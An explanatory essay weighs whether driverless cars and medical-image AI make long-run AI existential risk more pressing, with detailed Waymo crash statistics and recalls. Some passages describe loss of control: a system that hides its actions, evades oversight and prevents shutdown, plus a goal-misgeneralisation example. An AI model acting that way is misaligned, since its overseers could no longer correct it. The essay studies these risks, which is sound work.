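# Whether AI's present abilities in driving, medical imaging and news writing make its long-run existential risk more or less pressing

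## What does it mean to call a long-run risk from AI pressing?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines to do things for which people use their intelligence. AI systems now drive cars without a human at the wheel, flag suspected cancers in medical images and write news copy. There is also an older argument that a future system might become more capable than people in almost every respect, and that people might then lose control of it, possibly for good. Some writers take the successes in driving, medicine and writing as signs that such a system is coming and needs attention now. Others consider the same systems, including their faults, and conclude that attention should go to what AI is already doing to people.

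An early example of the first reading appeared in The Independent, a British newspaper, in May 2014. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) took a Hollywood film then in cinemas as an occasion to ask whether people were taking AI seriously enough. The four authors were the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook.

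### From self-driving cars to superintelligence

Hawking and colleagues listed self-driving cars among the recent landmarks of AI research, along with the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. They called these achievements symptoms of an arms race in information technology, driven by unprecedented investment and built on increasingly mature theory. They expected the coming decades to produce far more.

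The article in The Independent then argued that no physical law prevents particles from forming a machine that computes better than a human brain. It said an "explosive transition" was possible because a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, an idea it credited to Irving Good, who described it in 1965. Such a machine might outsmart financial markets, outdo human researchers at invention and human leaders at manipulation, and develop weapons that people cannot understand.

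The self-driving cars mentioned near the top of Hawking and colleagues' article support its case less than their placement suggests. They are evidence of investment and recent progress. The argument from physics doesn't depend on them, and it shows only that a superhuman machine could exist, not that anyone will build one or when. Hawking and colleagues gave no reason to think that further development of the methods that steer a car would yield a machine that outwits people at everything. They put no probability on the explosive transition. They also left open whether a superhuman machine would escape control, writing that the long-term impact of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all. In *We should take Skynet seriously*, a 2014 blog post that quoted an earlier version of the article, Wei fairly described it as a warning about what lies at the end of an extrapolation, but an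 extrapolation needs some reason to believe that the trend will continue.

The authors argued for urgency by analogy. If an alien civilisation sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would tell the aliens to call when they got here, yet the authors held that the world was treating AI in roughly this way. The analogy is a good argument for preparing early, provided the reader grants its premise. But in the analogy the aliens are certain to come and their rough arrival date is known, while neither is true of the danger from AI. Without that certainty and date, the argument still supports the more modest conclusion the authors drew, that few people outside a handful of non-profit institutes were doing serious research on the danger and that more should. A person can accept this conclusion and still think the danger quite improbable.

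Scientific American's later column *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* also went from self-driving cars, which had logged nearly two million miles on public roads, to worries about machines cleverer than people. In it, Tegmark supplied a premise that the 2014 article had left unstated. He said that people made many mistakes with fire before inventing the fire extinguisher, but that with human-level AI "we want to get things right the first time". If he is right, safeguards have to be ready before the system arrives, and we have to allow for the time they take to develop.

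### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and superintelligence

A narrow AI system does one kind of task, such as classifying photographs of skin lesions. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that performs many unrelated tasks. Large language models are the familiar example. They learn from huge quantities of text and can then summarise a document, write a computer program or answer a question about chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, makes the same distinction.

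The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is blurry. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of its type to a variety of other tasks. They also mention that a developer can further train a general-purpose model on a large collection of radiological images. A hospital might then be using a general-purpose model in what looks like a specialist product. Either kind of system can therefore read a scan, but doing so is weaker evidence of general ability when the system is narrow.

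Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. *Hyper intelligence*, an overview page from the engineering association IEEE, uses the common wording that such a system greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", and explains that "virtually all" excludes systems that beat people only at a bounded set of tasks. A program that finds melanomas better than any dermatologist would be superhuman at that task but no closer to meeting this definition than a pocket calculator is.

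An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* covers outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Because the loss must be permanent, Bostrom excludes a conventional world war or a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, which would be horrible and kill a great many people but from which humanity could eventually recover.

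People in the debate often use the term more loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, observes that most current discussion narrows the idea to extinction, although the philosophical literature also includes permanent collapse of civilisation and inescapable dystopias. It gives the example of Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. When he criticised the agenda of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, he used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasted them with immediate, tangible risks. Defenders of the concern can be careless too. According to the same analysis, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith never defines the term in his well-known essay "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"

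### The claim that people might lose control

The core existential claim is that if people build a system more capable than themselves, and it pursues aims they did not intend, they might be unable to correct it. When an ordinary product goes wrong, somebody notices, switches it off and repairs it. If a system could predict its operators, hide what it was doing and prevent a shutdown, they could not repair it, and an error in its aims would be permanent. This could happen even if the system were not conscious and did not hate anyone.

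AI systems already learn unintended aims on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The training had rewarded getting the coin and going to that spot equally, and the agent had learned the wrong aim. In a hypothetical example Tegmark gave Scientific American, a super-intelligent car told to reach the airport as fast as possible does so, but with helicopters in pursuit and a passenger covered in vomit. People can see and correct the error in both cases, but the existential claim concerns a system for which they no longer can.

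Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for such a loss of control. The system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, including planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting countermeasures. It must tend to use them that way, whether because somebody directs it to or because its aims are wrong. And people must deploy it where it has the opportunity, for instance by giving it access to cloud computing or authority to make payments. Bengio and colleagues also report that experts disagree widely about the risk. Some find outcomes as bad as extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

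The best-known public form of the concern is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the American non-profit released on 30 May 2023. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed.

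The sentence's brevity made it possible for so many people to agree, but it limits what their agreement shows. The sentence contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and it ranks the danger by comparing it with two others. People who expected superintelligence within five years and people who expected it in sixty could both sign it.

### Probability, stakes, arrival and lead time

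A risk is pressing when acting on it now, instead of later, would make a large difference to the outcome. Whether that holds depends on four quantities:

- probability, the chance that the catastrophe follows if nobody prepares for it;
- stakes, how much would be lost;
- time until arrival, how long before a system capable of causing it exists;
- lead time, how long it takes to develop safeguards and put them in place.

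Most arguments about urgency mention the time until a dangerous system arrives but leave out the time needed to prepare safeguards. Urgency depends on the gap between the two, the slack. Suppose safeguards need 15 years of work and people expect the dangerous kind of system in 40. The slack is 25 years, and a government could reasonably spend some of it on other things. If new evidence brings the expected arrival forward to 20 years, the slack falls to 5. The time until arrival has halved and the slack has fallen by four-fifths, although the danger is no more probable and no worse than before.

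A distant danger can also be pressing. If the danger is 40 years off and preparing for it takes 38, preparation must begin within two years. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, records two speakers arguing that existential risk should not dominate current priorities, because AI catastrophe is far off while other threats and ethical concerns are already here. Their argument may still be right, but as it stands it lacks a necessary premise about how long preparation takes.

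An expected date also hides the fact that nobody knows when the system will arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that it is equally likely to arrive in any year from now until a date twice as far away as the expected one. It is then easy to calculate the chance that the system arrives before the safeguards.

| Expected arrival | Slack if work starts now | Chance that safeguards are late if work starts now | The same chance if work starts in 5 years |
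|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 25 years | 18.75% | 25% |
| 20 years | 5 years | 37.5% | 50% |

Even with 25 years of slack on average, safeguards come too late in nearly one case in five. Waiting five years adds 6.25 percentage points when the expected arrival is 40 years away and 12.5 points when it is 20, so bringing the date forward doubles the price of the delay. Put generally, with T for the time until arrival, L for the lead time and d for the delay:

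cost of waiting = probability × stakes × [chance that T < L + d, minus chance that T < L]

The formula treats lead time as fixed, but sceptics reasonably object that engineers who can examine the actual system may work much faster than people who had to guess at its design decades earlier. If five years of waiting shortened the remaining work by five years, the work would finish no later. Acting too soon can also entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. They judge that managing loss of control could require "substantial advance preparation", but they attach no number of years to the phrase. The 15 years above is an illustration, and much of the disagreement about urgency is about the true figure.

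One response is to shorten the lead time in advance instead of trying to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that the timeline is uncertain. It argues that, because short timelines are plausible, leading developers need an "anytime" approach to safety, one they could put in place if the short timelines turned out to be right.

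Separating the four quantities also helps in interpreting evidence from present-day systems. A driverless taxi service that expands faster than anyone predicted might be a reason to revise the time until arrival. Its accident record is evidence about probability, if it is relevant to existential risk at all. The number of years engineers and regulators needed to make the cars safe enough for public roads could be a clue to lead time. None of these observations affects the stakes.

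### Felt urgency

Felt urgency is how soon and how strongly people think a risk needs action, whether or not they are right. It can rise while all four quantities stay the same. The 2014 article was prompted by a film, which does not change the lead time. The Scientific American column began with a writer who had always found robots disappointing but now saw cars driving themselves and Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voicing alarm. The cars and the alarm are both understandable reasons to start worrying. The cars are some evidence about the pace of progress, though how strong is disputed. The alarm of famous people is evidence only to the extent that they know something the writer does not.

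The opposite happens too. Slack shrinks year by year if no one works on safeguards, and nothing about that process is visible.

The 2023 Statement was mostly an attempt to change how urgent people felt the risk to be. In its preamble, the Center for AI Safety explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts shared the concern. The accompanying press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. That figure measures how many people were worried, not how great the danger is. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, came closer to an argument about how much time was left to prepare. He said that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before COVID-19, and that it was not too early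 to set up institutions so that AI would not catch people off guard.

### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Much of the debate uses a simpler division between "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers had defined these terms and found four different distinctions, although the terms seem to refer only to time.

The distinction between near-term and long-term AI issues can be drawn along four dimensions. The first is capabilities, or whether an issue arises from existing AI or something far more advanced. The second is impacts, or whether the consequences fall now or much later. The third is certainty, since "near-term" issues tend to be concrete and well understood and "long-term" ones speculative. The fourth is extremity, or whether a researcher cares about effects of every size or gives priority to the very largest.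 Each is a matter of degree, and a single author could switch between them. For example, Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a guide to AI policy careers by Miles Brundage that defined near-term issues by when they arise (society is "grappling with" them today) and long-term issues by how advanced the technology has to be.

Prunkl and Whittlestone use accidents involving self-driving cars as a stock example of a near-term issue, and they name medical diagnosis among the uses of narrow AI that raise such issues. Both examples are near-term in all four senses, which is perhaps why it seems natural to group the senses together. Other cases are near-term in only some of them. Existing algorithms may entrench injustices so deeply that the resulting inequality becomes irreversible, and applications that need large amounts of data may permanently change what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone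 feared that researchers were neglecting these very long-lasting effects of present-day technology because they belonged to neither the near-term nor the long-term camp.

The labels also lead people to talk past one another. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the idea that superhuman AI threatens humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom, the idea's best-known proponent, had never assumed that superintelligence was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was over how important and tractable it is to work on the problem today. In the terms above, Etzioni's evidence concerned the time until arrival, but Bostrom's case could rest on the stakes and the lead time.

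Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, made the sceptical case more effectively when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. He objects that work done this early cannot be productive, which would apply even if the danger were real. Prunkl and Whittlestone also explained that beliefs about the pace of progress matter so much to the dispute over which problems should have priority because someone who expects fast or sudden progress over the next few years will find preparation far more urgent than someone who expects gradual progress, with time to solve today's problems first.

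The labels "near-term" and "long-term" no longer describe the timing of AI risks well. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that "near-term" problems such as bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, while difficulties in controlling AI, the basis of many "long-term" worries, may cause significant harm within a decade, if they are not doing so already. They add that the labels make people concerned with "near-term" problems sound short-sighted and those concerned with "long-term" ones sound far-sighted.

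*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers it plausible that, before the end of this decade, developers will reach the level of capability at which many of the most severe risks are likely to emerge. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Only some of these futures put the supposedly long-term events a few years away. In those, a 15-year safeguards programme begun in 2026 would finish about a decade too late.

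## How well do driverless cars drive?

When Hawking and colleagues listed self-driving cars among the landmarks of AI research in 2014, hardly anyone outside the companies that built them could ride in one. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) reported in a June safety update that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, about twice the total distance covered by the self-driving cars in the Scientific American column. That is enough to compare with human driving. Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but in 2025 and 2026 they also made mistakes that most learners know to avoid, such as driving past stopped school buses and into lanes that road crews had closed.

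### How a driverless car works

Before a car carries passengers, engineers map the streets in detail, including lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. On the road, the car measures its surroundings with cameras and with lidar, which calculates distances by timing how long laser pulses take to return. Software combines these measurements, matches them to the map to locate the car, and identifies nearby vehicles, people and objects.

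The software then predicts where each road user may go over the next few seconds. A cyclist coming up behind a parked van will probably move out into the lane, but might brake instead. A planning program chooses a path and speed that leave room for both possibilities, obey the traffic rules and still make progress towards the destination. The cycle repeats many times a second because each new measurement can change the predictions.

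When a situation remains ambiguous, the software can ask a remote human agent for information about the scene, such as which of two lanes is open. Waymo says this remote assistance has been part of its design from the beginning and is one reason it has been able to expand safely.

The operating domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which a driverless car is designed to drive. Regulators have some control over it. Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved a wider domain in November 2025 that included San Diego and Sacramento. A company can also shrink the domain, which is often the quickest way to deal with a fault.

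Roadworks are difficult for a car that relies on a map made in advance. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains that when the road changes suddenly, the map no longer matches what the sensors measure. The software must then interpret displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures from the sensor data alone.

Driverless cars differ from the driver assistance sold in ordinary cars. The engineering body SAE International ranks automation by how much a person must still do, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the levels. At Level 2, which includes General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, the human driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. A Level 3 car does not need constant supervision in specified conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and take over on request. Waymo's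 cars are Level 4, so they need no human supervision within their operating domain. Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves in all conditions, do not yet exist.

A safety record at one level of automation is a poor guide to safety at another. Unlike a driverless taxi, a Level 2 car relies on its driver to supervise it, which is hazardous because the task is monotonous and many drivers trust the car too much.

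### The insurance institute's count

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers, published a comparison of Waymo with human drivers. The main difficulty was that companies and people report different crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began requiring companies to report crashes of automated vehicles in 2021. Until a 2025 amendment, they had to report even a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers report much less, and about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes never enter the official figures.

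The researchers took the companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. They then read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted crashes in which an airbag had deployed as reportable, but not those in which someone had complained of pain but left the scene. Of 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged, they judged 22 percent to be reportable.

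Eighty-nine of these police-reportable crashes involved Waymo cars, 64 of them in driverless operation. Waymo had covered about 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, so its driverless cars had roughly 1.3 crashes per million miles. IIHS calculated that this was 68 percent below the human rate in the same places and years. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, and crashes involving no other vehicle were 85 percent less frequent.

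*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they ran into the back of human-driven ones. The second finding counts against the suspicion that Waymo's cars avoid hitting others only by braking so abruptly that others hit them.

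The researchers had to judge which Waymo crashes a reasonable person would report to the police, and a different team might have judged differently. The remaining bias probably makes Waymo look worse, though, because the researchers counted every Waymo crash that deserved a police report, while the human total omits the many crashes that people should have reported but didn't.

A more serious limit is that the study gives a crash rate for only one company, because only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. The researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a former competitor, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but could not calculate a rate for either without mileage. Tesla's record is hard to judge for the same reason. KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries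 since they started in Austin in mid-2025. That record would be remarkable if the taxis had driven 50 million miles, but would mean little if they had driven only 100,000.

The study also provides little evidence about freeway driving. Waymo was the first American company to offer the public driverless freeway rides, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*, but it began after the study period ended. Driverless taxis also often travel empty, on the way to a passenger or a charging depot. An empty car has no occupants to injure in a crash, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one. Waymo accepts that this explains part of its lower rate of injury crashes. It adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its rate of airbag crashes is about as far below the human rate as its rate of injury crashes is.

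### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's published record, updated in September 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, Waymo reported 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82 percent fewer that set off an airbag and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The last figure is based on small numbers. The percentages imply that Waymo had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The company does not yet publish a separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a difference to be statistically meaningful.

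The human benchmark matters as much as the crash count. Waymo starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, leaving out freeways. It then makes two adjustments:

- Because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. It does not do this for airbag deployments or serious injuries.
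- Because crashes are more common in dense districts, it weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there.

The first adjustment raises the human injury rate by almost half. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82, which is still large. The second seems to have a bigger effect on comparisons between cities, where Waymo's results look quite different from the insurance institute's.

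| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with any reported injury, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The Austin difference is easier to explain than the San Francisco one, because Waymo began limited operation in Austin only in 2024 and the institute had few miles to work with. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 crashes per million miles, but its human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The 90 percent therefore mostly reflects how dangerous human driving is in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo's taxis drive most. It's reasonable to compare taxis in the city centre with people driving there, but the result then depends on a statistical model from Waymo's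 own research. The two columns also count different kinds of crash over different years, so the model's weighting may not fully explain the difference.

The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The comparison therefore shows the effect of replacing average driving with Waymo's cars, and an alert, sober driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for alert, sober drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. The benchmark also includes old cars with fewer safety features, but Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

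Both sets of results depend on mileage that Waymo supplied, but the insurance institute chose its own criterion for which crashes to count and also found a large reduction. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quoted in its June update, thought that consistent results across cities strengthened the conclusion. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the human drivers around them on ordinary streets in the cities studied.

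### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped and then drove on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo filed that December, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.

Waymo had also programmed its cars to make way for priority vehicles such as buses. This feature had not caused the problem before the August release. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting behind a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car forward to make room. An attempt to improve one part of the system had thus upset the balance between two rules in another part. No one was hurt, but police issued 12 citations, and Waymo installed new software in all 3,067 affected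 vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

The fix may not have been enough. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the company said the fix was fully in place. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then continued while a pupil was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

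### Closed freeway lanes and a policeman's hand signal

Waymo also had trouble with freeway roadworks. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a lane where crews were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to the software either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

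Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight more incidents. The company reduced its operating domain on 6 November to keep cars away from closures, but three days later three cars drove into coned-off lanes. By then the DMV had separately recorded other incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes one on Interstate 280 on 6 November. A Waymo car began to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

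On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". It wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction. Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways nationwide, and on 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be its entire driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn incidents. At the end of November it was keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy.

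The second recall that day concerned a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* gives the fullest account. The car recognised an officer's signal to stop and obeyed it. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain an instruction once the person who gave it was out of view. The company finished installing a fix on 6 November.

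Waymo has continued to expand on ordinary streets. In December it began letting passengers as young as 13 ride in six more cities, using accounts linked to a parent's, according to UA.News' *Компанія Waymo відкрила підліткам доступ до роботаксі у шести містах США*, which cites TechCrunch.

### Better than average, worse than a beginner

A crash rate is an average over all miles driven, most of them in ordinary conditions. People crash in these conditions because they get tired, drink, speed or look away, and software does none of these things. Waymo's results by type of crash fit this explanation. At junctions, where a moment's inattention is dangerous, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169. In many of these, another driver probably ran into the back of a Waymo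 car, which better software can only partly prevent.

Closed lanes and hand signals are so rare that they barely affect such an average. If all 24 entries into closed freeway lanes described above had ended in injury, and Waymo had added them to its published record, which excludes freeways, its reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82 to about 80 percent. If all 24 had caused a death or serious injury, the reduction in such crashes would have fallen from 95 percent to just over 50. Waymo could therefore report a large reduction in injury crashes even if its cars had a fault that could kill several road workers.

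Waymo answers doubts about how its cars handle difficult situations by pointing to their low crash rate. Its cars drive so far that they regularly meet pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights, and Waymo argues that the cars would crash more if they couldn't cope. This is a good argument for dangers that are common and often end in a collision, but a low crash rate doesn't rule out mistakes that are rare or usually end harmlessly, like driving through an empty stretch of a closed lane.

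A novice handles some of these cases well because she has general knowledge that she did not learn by driving. She knows that cones protect people at work, and that an officer who has told her to stop still means it after a lorry has passed between them. Engineers have to produce the same behaviour in a driving system through training examples, explicit rules and priorities among the rules. When conditions on the road differ from those in training, which researchers call distribution shift, the system may respond badly even after millions of miles. Some of Waymo's faults had a different cause. Its cars generally slowed or stopped at the school buses, so the software had evidently detected the bus but then gave priority to the wrong rule.

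Floods and power cuts have caused similar trouble. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of road, and the floodwater later carried a car off a road in San Antonio, according to KEDT. NHTSA said the fault was that the software might let the vehicle slow down and then drive into standing water.

In December 2025 a substation fire put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars should have treated each dark signal as an all-way stop, but many stopped and did not move on. The remote agents who would normally help had too many requests at once. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day. Staff had to clear about 60 cars by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Crash statistics do not include such delays.

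The blackout also shows why a fleet's errors differ from those of separate drivers. When one person misreads a set of cones, the driver behind may well read them correctly. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so if one mishandles a situation, the next is likely to do the same, as happened with seven cars on a single day in May. Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo installed its school-bus update in under two weeks, faster than any authority could retrain 3,000 human drivers, although the update proved inadequate.

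It is not clear that a novice would do better. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before deciding on the 2025 recall, but the filing does not give the rate. Without comparable human rates for these mistakes, the recalls alone cannot show whether Waymo's cars make them more often per mile than people do. They do show that the mistakes recurred after the company had identified them and tried to correct them.

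### What people forecast in the 2010s

Driverless cars are taking much longer to become common than forecasters in the 2010s expected. In August 2016 Ford announced that by 2021 it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride services. It never launched such a service, and in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing the driving system.

At the end of October 2018, California gave Waymo permission to test fully driverless cars on public roads (Billington, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*, 2018). According to Automotive Fleet, the company hoped to launch an autonomous ride-hailing service in Phoenix by the end of that year. It started a paid service there in December, but with employees behind the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the general public in 2020.

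Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the boldest of these predictions in April 2019, when he told investors that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in mid-2025 and, according to eWeek, still used human drivers when Waymo launched its freeway rides. By November 2026 Tesla had registered just over 1,500 autonomous vehicles in Texas, up from 42 in May, and the only other state it served was Florida.

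Waymo therefore launched a small service in one city about two years late, while Musk overestimated the size of a fleet by a factor of several hundred. A working demonstration was a poor guide to how soon companies could run driverless cars in large numbers, and many companies gave up. In California, the number of companies with permits to test with a driver has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and Cruise has lost its permits to operate without a driver.

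Once the service worked, though, it grew quickly. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, when it operated in 15 markets. A forecast that driverless taxis would remain a curiosity, based on the missed deadlines of 2020 and 2021, would also have proved wrong within about four years.

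## How well does AI detect skin cancer and read medical scans?

A program that reads medical images has a narrower job than a driverless car, because it usually answers one question about one still image. By 2017 such a program could match dermatologists at recognising skin cancer in photographs, but it has taken much longer to find out whether these programs help patients. The best evidence now comes from breast screening, where a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women reported its final results in January 2026. The skin tools that doctors use today catch most cancers but raise a great many false alarms, and nobody has tested them on enough people with dark skin to know how well they work for this group.

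### The 2017 skin cancer classifier

Researchers had tried for more than 30 years to automate the diagnosis of skin lesions, with limited accuracy, according to *What is AI?*, a review of the technology in dermatology. The review calls a 2017 study by Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford University a landmark. That study, *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, appeared in *Nature*.

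Esteva and colleagues used a neural network, a program that passes an image through many layers of simple calculations and outputs a probability for each possible diagnosis. The calculations depend on millions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network processes an image whose diagnosis the researchers already know. An algorithm then measures the output's error and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many repetitions, the network usually gives the right diagnosis a high probability, although nobody has written a rule describing what a melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, looks like.

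The Stanford team began with a Google network that had already learned to sort 1.28 million photographs into 1,000 object categories. They trained it further on skin images from 18 online collections and Stanford's own medical centre. The full set had 129,450 images of 2,032 diseases, which the team grouped into 757 classes for training. They set aside 1,942 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses for testing.

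*A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* reports a comparison in which a neural network and two dermatologists sorted skin images into benign growths, malignant growths and conditions that are not growths. The network was right 72.1 percent of the time and the doctors 65.8 percent on average. When there were nine groups to choose from, the network was right 55.4 percent of the time and the doctors 54.2 percent.

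The better-known comparison was closer to a decision doctors make. It used 376 biopsy-confirmed images and at least 21 dermatologists, who chose whether to biopsy or treat each lesion or to reassure the patient. The images tested whether the dermatologists could tell common carcinomas from harmless growths called seborrhoeic keratoses, and melanomas from ordinary moles, according to the abstract in The Kurzweil Library's *A deep learning algorithm outperforms some board-certified dermatologists*. The team ran the melanoma test twice, once with ordinary photographs and once with images taken through a dermoscope, a magnifier with its own light.

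HIT Consultant reported that the network matched the dermatologists in all three tests, with an "area under the curve" of at least 91 percent. This figure is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion, and guessing would produce 50 percent.

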